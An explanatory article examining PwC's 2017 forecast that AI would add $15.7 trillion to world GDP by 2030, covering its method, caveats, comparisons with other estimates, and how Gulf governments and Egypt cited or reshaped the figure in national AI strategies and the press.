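# PwC's 2017 forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to world GDP by 2030

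## What did PwC forecast, and what does the $15.7 trillion measure?

PwC, an international network of accounting, tax and consulting firms, published *Sizing the prize* in 2017. The study estimated that world GDP, the value of all goods and services produced in a year, could be up to 14% higher in 2030 than it would be without further adoption of AI. A 14% difference would be $15.7 trillion, which PwC described as more than the combined output of China and India at the time. The study expected every region to gain, and China to gain the most.

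PwC released the forecast on 27 June 2017, according to The Edge Malaysia's *AI to drive productivity, add US$15.7 trillion to GDP in 2030* (2017). Chainey's *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030* (2017) places the launch at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China. Eight months later, PwC published the method and fuller results in a technical report, *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), the source of most of the detail below.

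PwC, which sells advice on AI, wrote the 2017 brochure for executives. In the subtitle it asks what AI is worth "for your business", in the text it warns that doing nothing is not feasible, and in the back pages it offers readers a consultation. PwC was open about the connection between the brochure and its advisory business. In the technical report, it describes the brochure as making a "clear and compelling case for AI investment" and advertises its new AI strategy services. In *Leaders need to take responsibility for — and action on — responsible AI practices* (2019), PwC announced that companies would realise the $15.7 trillion only if they adopted responsible AI practices, and promoted its own toolkit for doing so. A large estimate was useful to PwC. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the places where PwC had to rely on judgement.

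### An annual amount, against a baseline

The $15.7 trillion is the extra output of a single year, 2030, not the sum of the gains from 2017 to 2030. It is also largely separate from the sales of AI companies. PwC cited a forecast that those sales would reach almost $50 billion by 2020. Most of the extra output would come from hospitals, factories and shops.

PwC expressed the amount in 2016 prices, which exclude later inflation, so the same gain would be a larger number in 2030 prices. PwC also converted national figures at market exchange rates. The common alternative, purchasing power parity, accounts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries, and it would give China and India more weight in the world total.

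The comparison is with a baseline, PwC's projection of GDP without the additional AI adoption that it models. PwC put world GDP at about $75 trillion in 2016 and projected a baseline of about $114 trillion for 2030. Adding $15.7 trillion gives $129.7 trillion, which is 13.8% above the baseline (hence "14%"). The annual growth rates that these totals imply over the fourteen years are easy to work out:

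- baseline: (114 ÷ 75)^(1/14) − 1 ≈ 3.0% a year
- with the modelled AI gain: (129.7 ÷ 75)^(1/14) − 1 ≈ 4.0% a year

The $15.7 trillion forecast amounts to roughly one extra percentage point of world growth every year from 2016 to 2030. With that increase, the world economy would grow about a third faster than PwC otherwise expected.

In PwC's model, adopting AI raises GDP to a permanently higher level, but the boost to the growth rate fades once the economy has adjusted. PwC made no claim about growth after 2030.

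PwC defines AI broadly, to include chatbots, machine learning, robots and self-driving vehicles. The $15.7 trillion excludes the effect of AI that firms had already installed by 2017, which is part of the baseline. It also excludes technologies that nobody had yet conceived of, though the boundary is blurry. Five years before ChatGPT, the brochure listed individualised AI-created content among its longer-term possibilities.

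### Where the gain comes from

PwC attributes $6.6 trillion of the 2030 gain to higher productivity and $9.1 trillion to higher consumption. Labour productivity (output per hour worked) rises as firms automate some tasks and equip workers to do others better. Consumption rises because AI improves products or tailors them to individual customers, so people buy more. The resulting profits attract new firms, whose competition lowers prices. PwC also modelled the time that AI products save consumers and found that it added almost nothing.

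On these numbers, productivity accounts for 42% of the gain in 2030, yet PwC also states that it accounts for about 55% of the gains over 2017 to 2030. Both figures can be true because productivity gains start early and level off after about 2025, while consumption gains come later, as new firms enter the market, and overtake productivity gains only in the late 2020s. Suppose, for illustration, that productivity adds 2, 5 and 6 in three successive years while consumption adds 0, 2 and 9. Consumption then makes up 60% of the final year's gain (9 out of 15), but productivity makes up 54% of the three-year total (13 out of 24).

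PwC's regional results for 2030 are below. The percentages are shares of each region's baseline GDP, and small mismatches in the sums come from rounding.

| Region | Total gain | Gain in dollars | From productivity | From consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 26.1% | $7.0 trillion | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| North America | 14.5% | $3.7 trillion | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| Southern Europe | 11.5% | $0.7 trillion | 4.1% | 7.5% |
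| Developed Asia | 10.4% | $0.9 trillion | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| Northern Europe | 9.9% | $1.8 trillion | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets | 5.6% | $1.2 trillion | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Latin America | 5.4% | $0.5 trillion | 1.7% | 3.7% |

China and North America together account for $10.7 trillion, almost 70% of the total. PwC's "North America" is the United States and Canada, with Mexico counted in Latin America, and its "China" includes Hong Kong. The group "Africa, Oceania and other Asian markets", called the rest-of-world region from here on, includes countries as different as India, Russia, Australia and the Gulf states. PwC lacked data on this region and modelled no AI adoption there, so the 5.6% is what these countries would gain by trading with places that do adopt AI.

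In the table, $7.0 trillion is 26.1% of China's baseline GDP, so that baseline must be about $27 trillion. The same division gives about $25.5 trillion for North America. PwC was therefore assuming that China would have a larger economy than North America by 2030 even without the extra AI, and part of China's lead in dollar gains comes from that assumption.

The summary sheet for PwC's *Sizing the prize* (2017) lists the largest gain in healthcare, at $5.1 trillion (20.7%), followed in dollar terms by manufacturing at $4.0 trillion (11.9%), financial services at $2.1 trillion (10.0%), and retail and consumer goods at $2.0 trillion (14.8%). The "healthcare" label is misleading because the sector with the 21% gain in the technical report also includes education, public services and recreation.

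### PwC's own caveats

PwC gives two reasons for caution in a box in the brochure headed "Net effect of AI, not growth prediction". One is that the study isolates the effect of AI and assumes that everything else goes as expected. A trade war, a financial crisis or a jump in commodity prices could cancel the gain in the published GDP figures, and a boom could inflate it. So if world GDP is $114 trillion in 2030, that alone won't show that AI added nothing.

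A harder problem is that the $114 trillion baseline may already include part of the $15.7 trillion. PwC built the baseline from population growth, growth in the capital stock (machines, buildings and the like) and technological change, and it assumed that technology would keep improving at its historical average rate. That average already reflects the big inventions of earlier periods. If those older technologies are now contributing less to growth, the world needs a new one just to stay on the 3.0% path, and AI may be that technology.

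In 2017 PwC called it "very difficult" to tell how much of the gain would be additional and how much would merely sustain the trend. The technical report repeats this difficulty, but PwC assumes that future AI would have a larger effect than the past trend in AI, which it calls "reasonable". The model doesn't test this assumption, but both the 4.0% growth path and any reading of the $15.7 trillion as an addition to normal growth depend on it.

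PwC also assumed that new firms would be able to enter markets as easily as they could at the time. It conceded, only in the technical report, that this might not hold if a few companies kept the valuable data to themselves. The brochure tells executives that companies that move early could use their customer data to build an "unassailable" advantage. If early movers can lock out their rivals, fewer new firms will enter and bring prices down. That would reduce the forecast consumption gain, because most of that gain in PwC's model comes from new entrants.

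PwC's wording was already less cautious by the time the figure reached the press. The brochure's cover states that GDP "could be up to 14% higher", but the press release, *AI to drive GDP gains of $15.7 trillion with productivity improvements* (2017), states that it "will be 14% higher". Chainey repeated the "will be" for the World Economic Forum's readers. Even the technical report is inconsistent, with "up to 14%" in the summary and "will be 14% higher" in a table a few pages later.

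The missing words "up to" matter because $15.7 trillion was the highest result of the four scenarios PwC ran for the technical report. It came from the main scenario. The lowest result, $11.2 trillion, came from a scenario in which the world takes until 2040 to reach the level of adoption first expected by 2030. But $15.7 trillion is not a strict upper limit. PwC thought the figure might be conservative, since it left out adoption in India and the rest of its region.

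### How the figure compares with other forecasts

PwC's technical report presents its result alongside three earlier estimates. The figures are hard to compare because each measures something different.

The smallest estimate comes from the consultancy Analysis Group. In *Global Economic Impacts Associated with Artificial Intelligence*, a study funded by Facebook, Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2016) looked at how earlier technologies, namely investment in IT, broadband, mobile phones and industrial robots, had affected growth. They derived a range of $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion over ten years, with outer bounds of $359.6 billion and $5.89 trillion. PwC read the range as a ten-year total, which averages $149 billion to $295 billion a year, well under 1% of world GDP. The range could also be read as the gain reached by the end of the decade, but even then the top of the main range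 is less than a fifth of PwC's figure. Chen and colleagues doubted that anyone could produce a single accurate estimate, so they gave a range.

In January 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, McKinsey's research arm, estimated that automation could raise global productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.4 percent a year. PwC's extra percentage point of growth falls inside that range, but the two estimates are not directly comparable. According to PwC's summary, McKinsey's estimate covers about fifty years, counts only the gains from machines replacing labour, and does not specify whether those gains are additional to the historical trend. PwC reached a similar rate only by including its consumption channel.

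The boldest forecast is in Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate* (2016). Accenture, another consulting firm, covered only twelve developed economies, excluding China, and looked ahead to 2035. It projected that AI would raise annual growth in the United States from 2.6% to 4.6% and add $8.3 trillion to the country's gross value added, a measure similar to GDP. According to PwC, that would make the American economy 35% larger than it would otherwise be. PwC's own forecast for the United States and Canada, a 14.5% gain by 2030, works out to about one percentage point of extra growth a year, compared with Accenture's two.

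A later McKinsey forecast is similar in size to PwC's but measures the gain differently. In *Assessing the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a paper for the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, McKinsey estimated that AI could add about $13 trillion of output by 2030, after subtracting around $7 trillion for transition costs and other negative effects. It described the gain as 16% more than "today", so the percentage is relative to the economy of 2018 rather than a projected baseline for 2030. That is why McKinsey's percentage is higher than PwC's although its dollar amount is lower.

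In *AI adoption could boost global GDP by an additional 15 percentage points* (2025), PwC again forecast about one extra percentage point of growth a year, and warned that the gain is "not guaranteed". The projected gain has barely changed since the 2017 forecast, but the forecast's end date has moved from 2030 to 2035.

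## How did PwC calculate the figure, and why does China gain most?

PwC estimated how much AI would raise workers' productivity and improve products, then fed both estimates into a model of the world economy to calculate the effect on GDP. China has the largest gain, 26%, even though PwC expected it to adopt AI more slowly than North America, northern Europe or the richer Asian economies. Most of China's lead over North America comes from the model's assumptions about competition and trade.

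### Computers and machinery as a stand-in for AI

No statistics on AI use went back far enough to show its effect on productivity, so PwC added up each industry's software, databases, computer hardware and machinery, divided the total by the number of workers, and treated the result as AI per worker. Most of the data came from KLEMS, a set of databases on what industries use and produce, and covered 1997 to 2015.

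PwC then ran a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity moves with another while holding other influences fixed. In simplified form:

growth in output per hour = β × growth in AI per worker + other influences + industry trend + error

The other influences were other capital, research spending and the share of workers with higher education. The elasticity β is the percentage change in productivity that goes with a 1% change in AI per worker. PwC estimated it for one country in each region and applied the result to the whole region.

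| Region | Country used | National elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| China | China | 0.94 |
| North America | United States | 0.51 |
| Developed Asia | South Korea | 0.50 |
| Northern Europe | United Kingdom | 0.21 |
| Southern Europe | Spain | 0.20 |
| Latin America | Argentina | 0.10 |

10% more "AI" per worker was associated with about 9.4% more output per hour in China and 2.1% more in Britain. PwC attributes China's higher figure to catch-up, arguing that good technology helps more where productivity starts low.

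One problem with this measure is that it counts new looms bought by a Chinese factory in 2003 as an addition to the country's stock of "AI". PwC argues that the estimate is still sound as long as AI affects productivity in the same way as the other technologies in the group. That may turn out to be roughly true, but the data from 1997 to 2015 cannot show whether it is, and this is what one would want a study of AI to find out.

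PwC has a better answer to the objection that equipment and productivity just happened to grow together. It compared year-to-year changes and gave each industry its own trend, which removes any steady parallel growth. Allowing for shocks that hit all industries in the same year did not change the results significantly. These steps don't rule out that a boom in one industry raises output per hour and pays for new equipment at the same time. The equations for China and Spain also failed a standard test of whether a regression has the right mathematical form, and the Chinese equation matters most for the headline figure. PwC replied that its equations were only meant as approximations.

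Some of the estimates rest on very little data, such as Argentina's, which uses 12 observations. Of PwC's 35 industry elasticities, nine were not statistically significant even at the 90% level, meaning they could not be confidently distinguished from zero. PwC used them anyway, arguing that an uncertain estimate is still the best one available and that an effect of exactly zero is implausible. That defence is reasonable, but PwC weakened it by setting negative estimates to zero. Random error pushes estimates up as well as down, and this rule corrects only the downward errors. This made little difference, because only two estimates were negative and both were tiny.

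PwC counts manufacturing and construction as 60% of China's economy, but the sector's elasticity is 0.44, which is less than half the national figure of 0.94 and not statistically significant. The same sector's elasticity in the US is 0.60. PwC calculated its productivity inputs industry by industry, so the national figure does not describe the largest part of the Chinese economy in the model.

The appendix also contains discrepancies involving the national elasticities, which are 0.35 for the United States and 0.83 for South Korea. The US discrepancy probably reflects a correction. The original US data stopped in 2007, so PwC built a second model with data to 2015 and raised its industry estimates by the difference. PwC does not explain the South Korean discrepancy.

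### How many jobs machines take over

To turn an elasticity into a forecast, PwC had to estimate how much AI per worker would grow by 2030. Suppose 100 workers share 100 units of AI capital. Firms automate 20 of the jobs and spend some of the saved wages on 20 more units. The remaining 80 workers then share 120 units, so AI per worker rises by 50%. Multiplying that 50% by an elasticity of 0.94 gives a 47% rise in productivity, while an elasticity of 0.21 gives about 10%. The number of jobs automated affects the result in two ways, because automation both shrinks the workforce and frees money for more AI.

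PwC added a second source of growth, the AI that firms buy to help existing workers. It forecast this by extending a straight-line trend in 10 to 15 years of data, and admitted the method was less robust than it would have liked.

The job estimates come from PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), which appeared three months before the brochure. PwC trained an algorithm on an OECD survey of the tasks people do at work, and concluded that 38% of American jobs, 30% of British jobs and 21% of Japanese jobs were at high risk of automation by the early 2030s, meaning a probability of at least 70%. Such estimates depend heavily on method. The Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne had put the American share at 47%, while Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, using the same survey as PwC, had put it at 9%. PwC argued that the 9% was an artefact of a technique that pushed most jobs towards the middle of the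 risk scale.

In that article PwC stressed that firms might not automate all these jobs, for economic, legal and regulatory reasons. In the technical report, PwC assumed that every job with a probability of automation above 0.7 would disappear, before adjusting for slower adoption in some regions. Five months later, in PwC's *UK Economic Outlook* (2018), its economists thought it reasonable to scale their British estimates down "by a factor of two thirds" to allow for such barriers. The phrase is ambiguous, but it implies a cut of at least a third. PwC did not publish a version of the $15.7 trillion forecast with a similar cut.

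China was not in the OECD survey, so PwC used South Korea in its place. The two countries differ greatly, but PwC argued that both have low automation potential, for different reasons. It thought firms in China could not automate a large share of the workforce by 2030 because the workforce was too large and spread out and had too few robots to begin with. Using South Korea probably lowered the estimate of China's gain. PwC notes elsewhere in the report that countries with more manufacturing usually face more automation, which would suggest a higher figure for China.

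North America did best on these inputs because it had the highest automation potential and its high wages meant that each automated job saved more money. China's advantage was its small stock of AI capital per worker, so the same spending raised that stock by a larger percentage.

### Pricing better products

For the consumption channel, PwC and Fraunhofer, a European research organisation, collected nearly 300 uses of AI and scored each from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The economic model used three of these: personalisation, quality and time saved. A quality score of 5 meant a matter of life and death, such as a car that avoids accidents, and a 1 meant almost no difference to the customer. The sector containing health and education averaged 4.3 for personalisation, compared with 1.0 for energy and mining.

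A score is not an economic quantity, and PwC needed a different conversion for each criterion.

- **Personalisation.** PwC took a survey by Deloitte, a rival consulting firm, in which consumers would pay on average 25% more for a personalised product. The top score of 5 earned the full premium for the industry and a score of 1 earned nothing, with most of the increase near the top of the scale. PwC then converted the premium into an equivalent increase in the variety of goods on sale, using a study of new brands in American cities.
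- **Time saved.** PwC used data from a phone app called Sleep Alarm to estimate how many waking hours people have in each region, then converted the scores into fractions of those hours.
- **Quality.** PwC found no suitable literature, so it asked its own UK economists for the lowest benefit that could reasonably go with each score.

The sleep app is the oddest source in the study and the least important, since time savings added almost nothing to GDP. Personalisation and quality each account for about half of the $9.1 trillion consumption gain. The Deloitte survey covered fifteen product lines, including clothing, holidays, restaurants and soft drinks. One was "health and wellness", but that is quite different from hospitals and schools, where PwC expected personalisation to matter most. People also tend to say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do in shops. For quality,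 asking colleagues for the lowest reasonable figure was a sensible precaution, but several trillion dollars of the estimated gain still depend on their judgement.

The scores describe the average product in developed economies, so they contain no direct evidence about Chinese consumers. The resulting inputs differ much less between regions than the productivity inputs do.

### How fast AI spreads

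PwC assumed that AI adoption would follow the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it neared its limit. PwC thought the standard curve was too flat at both ends, so it averaged the curve with a straight line.

PwC then assumed slower AI adoption in some regions, based on the Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on 81 indicators of things like infrastructure, education and political conditions. It treated the top score as meaning no barriers to adoption. A region with 77% of the top score would take about 30% longer to complete the adoption expected by 2030. Latin America was slowest, with China and southern Europe in the middle. The index is a crude measure of readiness for AI, but the larger problem is that measuring countries against the leader leaves out any barrier the leader also faces.

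### New firms, lower prices and the Chinese lead

The last step was a general equilibrium model, a system of equations that represents how households, firms and governments respond to one another and to trade. PwC's version divides the world into seven regions and seven sectors. In the model, better products and cheaper production both set off the same cycle. New firms enter and bring prices down, so households can afford more, which raises profits again and attracts more firms, until the economy settles at a higher level of output.

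This process favours China because PwC assumed that Chinese markets were less competitive at the start, and a new firm lowers prices more where it has fewer competitors. China also exports a great deal, so it can sell AI-enhanced goods to other regions. In the model, some of those exports go to North America and reduce the gain there.

Two of PwC's results show how much of China's lead comes from this step. PwC put the direct boost to labour productivity at 57% in North America, the highest of any region (the lowest was 4%). But after the model has run, the productivity channel adds 13.3% to China's GDP and only 6.7% to North America's. Similarly, PwC describes the two regions' inputs for the sector containing health and education as comparable in size, but the sector gains 40% in China and 26% in North America.

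In the brochure, PwC gave executives other reasons for China's lead: manufacturing's large share of the country's GDP and the high rate at which Chinese firms reinvest their profits. Manufacturing and construction together contribute $2.5 trillion of China's $7.0 trillion gain, the largest gain of any sector in any region. But the brochure leaves out weak competition, which is a major part of the technical explanation.

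That omission matters because the competition effect is fragile. PwC at one point calls China's markets only "marginally less competitive", but elsewhere says that this makes the effect of entry on prices "much larger" than in other regions. The effect also depends on PwC's assumption that firms can enter markets as easily as in 2017, and PwC ran no scenario with restricted entry. If control of data kept rivals out, every region would lose part of its gain, but China would have the most to lose because it benefits most from entry. If Chinese markets are less competitive because they are hard to enter, the new entry that produces China's extra gain in the model is also less likely to happen.

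PwC acknowledges that the main settings of such models follow the expected path of the world economy and are not tailored to individual countries. This is a reason to trust the ranking of regions less than the world total. PwC also says that economists have checked very few of these models against history. It names the GTAP model, whose database it used, as an exception, but one of the two checks it cites concerned swings in agricultural prices.

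### What PwC tested

PwC reran the model under three alternative assumptions.

| Scenario | Gain in 2030 | Gain as share of baseline GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | $15.7 trillion | 13.8% |
| Quality effect 35% smaller | $15.2 trillion | 13.3% |
| Delayed adoption, then a rapid catch-up by 2030 | $14.2 trillion | 12.5% |
| Slow adoption, reaching the 2030 level only in 2040 | $11.2 trillion | 9.8% |

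PwC tested the weakest conversion by cutting the quality effect by 35%. The total GDP gain fell by only $0.5 trillion, which is reassuring because a proportional fall might have been about $1.6 trillion. PwC attributes the smaller fall to less distinctive products being easier to trade between regions, which makes up for some of the loss.

Slow adoption hurts China most. Its share of the world gain falls from 44% to 37%, which implies that its own gain falls from $7.0 trillion to about $4.1 trillion. That drop is nearly two thirds of the $4.5 trillion lost worldwide.

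PwC concluded that only the pace of adoption made a material difference, but it hadn't varied the elasticities, the automation estimates or the index scores. It defended this by saying that they came from respected data, established methods and expert judgement, and that it had already tested the regressions statistically. Such tests can show whether an equation fits the past, but not whether computers and machinery are a good guide to AI. The correction to the American data also changed one elasticity substantially, even though the underlying idea stayed the same. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the $11.2 trillion as a minimum.

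Outside economists seem to have published little or nothing that examines PwC's calculation, though some have studied similar questions. Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, built a general equilibrium model of Australia and found that generative AI could raise GDP by 29.8% over roughly two decades. The result depended critically on how they assumed productivity gains were spread across tasks. Assuming more very large gains roughly doubled the effect on GDP, while the standard settings for how easily buyers and firms switch between goods and inputs mattered much less. Their model is too different from PwC's to confirm or refute it, but their results suggest that PwC held fixed the kind of assumption most worth varying. Household consumption in their model rose by only 16.2%, because much of the extra output went into equipment. PwC's headline figure also measures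 GDP, so it too may overstate what households would gain.

Lennox and Dixon summarise other estimates of the productivity gain from generative AI, which vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a total gain of 0.66% over a decade. Aghion and Bunel estimate about that much every year, and an OECD study estimates 0.4% to 1.3% a year for Britain and the United States. PwC's productivity channel for North America adds just under 0.5% a year, towards the low end of the OECD range. By this rough comparison, PwC's productivity forecast was not unusually high, at least beside those of the less sceptical economists. Its total is so large because of the consumption channel, where the evidence is weaker.

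### The region where nobody adopts AI

The rest-of-world region's 5.6% gain comes entirely through trade, since PwC lacked the data to model AI adoption there. It said in particular that it had nothing it could apply to India. (India and Russia do appear in its own list of countries covered by KLEMS, though the automation survey and the product index were still missing.)

PwC did not mention this in its brochure. There and in its summary sheet, it attributed developing countries' smaller gains to "the much lower rates of adoption of AI technologies expected". That explanation fits Latin America, where PwC modelled adoption and expected it to be slow. For the rest-of-world region, it presents a gap in the data as a forecast. In PwC's model, that region adopts no AI but still gains slightly more than Latin America, which gains 5.4%.

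## How have governments used the figure, especially in the Gulf?

Governments in the region have mostly used a spin-off of the forecast, in which PwC estimated that AI could add $320 billion to the economies of the Gulf states and Egypt in 2030. The UAE and Egypt cite PwC in their national AI strategies. Saudi Arabia and Qatar don't, although the Saudi data and AI authority has announced an almost identical sum without naming a source. Egypt first used PwC's estimate as a reason to have a strategy and later made it an official target.

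### The $320 billion study

PwC's Middle East firm released the regional figures on 11 February 2018 in *US$320 billion by 2030?*, along with a press release, *AI to contribute $320 billion USD to Middle East GDP by 2030*. PwC used "Middle East" to mean Egypt and the six Gulf monarchies in the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC).

| Economy | Gain in 2030 | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $135.2 billion | 12.4% |
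| UAE | $96.0 billion | 13.6% |
| Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar together | $45.9 billion | 8.2% |
| Egypt | $42.7 billion | 7.7% |
| All seven | $320 billion | 11% |

Some of these dollar amounts come from later documents. *Desert mirages to digital realities*, a report by PwC's consulting arm, Strategy&, gives those for the UAE and the four smaller Gulf states, and Egypt's first AI strategy gives Egypt's. All the amounts add up to $319.8 billion, so they almost certainly come from the same calculation.

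The regional study gave Gulf governments estimates for their own countries, which the global study lacked. It forecast that construction and manufacturing would gain the most, at $99 billion, followed by energy, utilities and resources at $78 billion, and the public sector, including health and education, at $59 billion. Relative to their size, retail and hospitality would gain the most (19%) and the energy group the least (6.3%). PwC attributed the lead of the UAE and Saudi Arabia to their investment in AI and their places in the top 50 of the Global Innovation Index.

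Little is known about how PwC got these numbers. In the global study, it had modelled no AI adoption in the Gulf because it lacked data. For the regional study, it says it estimated automation, AI's effect on productivity and product improvements for every industry in the Middle East. The explanation takes up about half a page and includes no elasticities, baseline or alternative scenarios. Readers can't tell from it whether PwC found new data or borrowed estimates from other countries, as it did when it used South Korea's automation figures for China.

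The regional and global studies are also inconsistent. If $320 billion is 11% of the seven countries' GDP, their combined GDP in 2030 must be about $2.9 trillion. The average gain for their region in the global study was 5.6%, which would come to about $160 billion, or half as much. PwC nevertheless describes the $320 billion as 2% of the global benefits of AI. That percentage divides the regional study's gain by the global study's $15.7 trillion, which probably doesn't include the full $320 billion.

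A second check is less flattering. PwC charted how fast AI's contribution would grow from 2018 to 2030, and Saudi Arabia's rate was 31.3% a year. Working backwards from $135.2 billion at that rate gives about $5 billion in 2018:

135.2 ÷ 1.313^12 ≈ 5.1

In the same study, PwC cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that spending on AI systems in the Middle East and Africa was $37.5 million in 2017. For PwC's forecast to hold, AI would have had to add more than a hundred times that amount to Saudi GDP alone in 2018. PwC defines AI more broadly than IDC, which could explain part of the gap.

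### The UAE had a strategy first

The UAE launched its AI strategy in October 2017 and appointed a minister of state for AI. PwC published its regional study four months later and mentioned the launch in it, so the regional forecast can't have prompted the strategy. The global study was already out when the strategy launched, but it contained no figure for the UAE.

The UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* cites PwC's forecast that AI will contribute AED 353 billion, or 13.6% of the country's GDP, by 2030. It uses the forecast as evidence that AI is worth pursuing but sets no target based on it. The document probably dates from 2018, since it describes preparations for a summit in 2019.

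The headline number, in the minister's foreword, is the government's own estimate of up to AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in extra growth. Officials calculated it from national accounts by assuming that every industry automates as fully as current technology allows. They noticed that it was close to PwC's figure and called the match "almost a coincidence" because the methods differed.

The similarity between the UAE government's estimate and PwC's is more of a coincidence than it appears, and neither estimate supports the other. The government describes its AED 335 billion as a 26% increase in output, which implies an economy of about AED 1.3 trillion. PwC's AED 353 billion is 13.6% of about AED 2.6 trillion, its projection for the economy in 2030. The government therefore expected AI to have almost twice the proportional effect that PwC did, and the two sums are close only because PwC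 applied its percentage to an economy twice the size.

The government's own estimates, which were not PwC's, did influence policy. Officials write that a potential gain of AED 136 billion in services and trade "played a significant role" in making tourism a priority. They also cite potential gains of AED 91 billion in resources and utilities as a reason for choosing energy, and AED 19 billion as a reason for choosing logistics. This is the clearest example in any of the Gulf strategies of economic estimates affecting a decision. However, the services and trade figure was only a loose guide for choosing tourism, since it covers far more than that industry.

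### Saudi Arabia and Qatar did without it

In March 2020 the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) said it expected AI to contribute SR500 billion, or $133 billion, to the kingdom's GDP by 2030, according to Arab News' *Artificial Intelligence to add more than $133bn to Saudi Arabia's GDP* (2020). PwC's forecast for the kingdom, $135.2 billion, is SR507 billion at the riyal's fixed exchange rate. SDAIA was probably rounding PwC's forecast, but this is a guess, because the article gives no source for the figure.

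Seven months later the number was gone. SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) contains no citation of PwC and no GDP figure for AI. Its goals for 2030 are things that officials can count:

- about 40% of the workforce trained in basic data and AI skills
- about 15,000 local specialists and 5,000 experts
- about 300 start-ups
- about SR75 billion ($20 billion) of investment, with SR30 billion of it from abroad

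SDAIA says it based its choice of five priority sectors partly on unnamed "AI thought leadership reports". PwC's could be among them, but helping to choose sectors would be a much smaller role than setting the goals.

Qatar also made its case for AI without a GDP forecast. The Qatar Computing Research Institute wrote the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Qatar* (2019) as a blueprint, and the government adopted it on 29 October 2019, according to QCAI, the institute's AI centre. The strategy warns that Qatar might fail to diversify its economy if it stayed out of AI, and that software could replace its citizens' office jobs. Clerical work employed 23% of working Qatari men and 28% of working women. The only consulting firm's estimate it quotes is McKinsey's, that large technology companies spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016.

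### Egypt turned a forecast into a target

Egypt relied on PwC more than any Gulf state did, and its use of the number changed over time.

In *Egypt National AI Strategy* (2021), the National Council for Artificial Intelligence reports PwC's estimate for Egypt as "around 7.5%" of GDP by 2030, calls it conservative given Egypt's potential, and makes raising that share a main objective. The Council also ranks Egypt seventh in the region, behind every Gulf state. PwC's figures can't support that ranking, because they combine Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar into a single estimate.

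In a later chapter on monitoring, the council gives the exact forecast, $42.7 billion or 7.7% of GDP, as an example of the overall impact it wants to track. Elsewhere it states without a source that AI will add $15 trillion to the world economy, and that leading countries could owe AI "up to 25% of their GDP growth". The second claim may be a garbled version of PwC's result for China, which was that GDP would be 26% higher, not that AI would account for a quarter of its growth.

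Egypt issued a second strategy on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Council for Artificial Intelligence unveiled second edition of National AI Strategy*. *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) quotes the global forecast accurately this time, including the words "up to 14% higher", but gets Egypt's own number wrong. Its first goal for 2030 is for the information and communications technology (ICT) sector to contribute 7.7% of GDP, and the footnote leads to PwC's Middle East document.

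PwC's 7.7% was its forecast of AI's effect on the whole Egyptian economy, including farms, shops and hospitals, not just software firms. For technology, media and telecommunications, PwC expected a gain of only $10 billion across all seven countries, less than a quarter of the $42.7 billion it forecast for Egypt alone.

Both readings have appeared since then. In September 2025 the communications minister, Amr Talaat, said Egypt aimed to raise AI's share of GDP to 7.7%, according to Ahram Online's *Egypt targets 7.7% AI contribution to GDP by 2030* (2025). Five months later, Egypt's contact for an OECD policy database submitted an entry, *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), that lists 7.7% as a target for the ICT sector. The strategy is still in use, and Egypt submitted it to a United Nations working group in August 2026, according to ITU's *Egypt National AI Strategy,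 2nd Edition (2025-2030)* (2026).

Some sources also repeat PwC's figure for Egypt without naming PwC. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Projects AI to Contribute 7.7% of National GDP by 2030* (2025) credits it to "national projections", and a consultant quoted by Daily News Egypt credits it to government forecasts. Readers could easily think that the Egyptian government had done its own calculation and confirmed PwC's.

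The ICT version is a misreading, but it is the more practical target because statisticians can measure what a sector produces. To measure a 7.7% gain in GDP from AI, they would need to know how large the Egyptian economy would have been without it.

### What happened to the number in the press

Some of the changes began with PwC. In its 2018 press release, PwC wrote that AI "could contribute" $320 billion and, a few lines later, that it "will contribute" that amount. Gulf News kept the "will" in its report *AI to contribute $320b to Middle East GDP by 2030*. PwC also switches between a gain "in 2030", which is clearly one year's output, and a gain "by 2030", which is easy to misread as a running total.

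Later articles misreported PwC's numbers. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia set to be biggest gainer from artificial intelligence* (2023) describes the 31.3% annual growth rate as Saudi Arabia's "share" of AI's expansion in the region. Thomson Reuters' *UAE digital economy strategy fuels tech transformation* attributes the whole region's $320 billion to the UAE alone, more than three times PwC's forecast for that country. Khaleej Times' *AI expected to contribute over $96 billion to the UAE's GDP* (2025) gives the right amount but changes the year from 2030 to 2031, the end date of the UAE's strategy.

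The UAE's state news agency repeated PwC's 13.6% figure for the country in February 2025, in a story the newspaper Aletihad published as *UAE strengthens its global leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The story also said the UAE was expected to rank third globally, after China and the United States, for AI's contribution to the economy. PwC's numbers support that ranking only as a share of GDP, and only if one country is compared with whole regions such as northern Europe. In dollars, PwC expected the UAE to gain $96 billion, less than a fifth of the gain it expected in Latin America.

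The most common distortion is to present the forecast as new. The 2023 Arab News article treats the five-year-old study as news, even though it quotes a business ranking from 2017. *Why the middle east is betting big on AI* (2024), an article that PwC republished on its own website, attributes a passage from the 2018 study to PwC's "2024 business highlights". Khaleej Times' *AI expected to contribute $260b to the GCC economy* (May 2025) attributes the $320 billion to a "latest report", then promotes a Chinese AI company entering the Gulf. Its $260 billion figure for the GCC is also wrong, since PwC's figures for the six states add up to $277 billion.

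Two months after that article, *UAE poised to lead Middle East's $232 billion tech-climate transformation* (2025) contained a new PwC forecast for the Middle East, a gain of $232 billion by 2035 from AI and climate resilience together.

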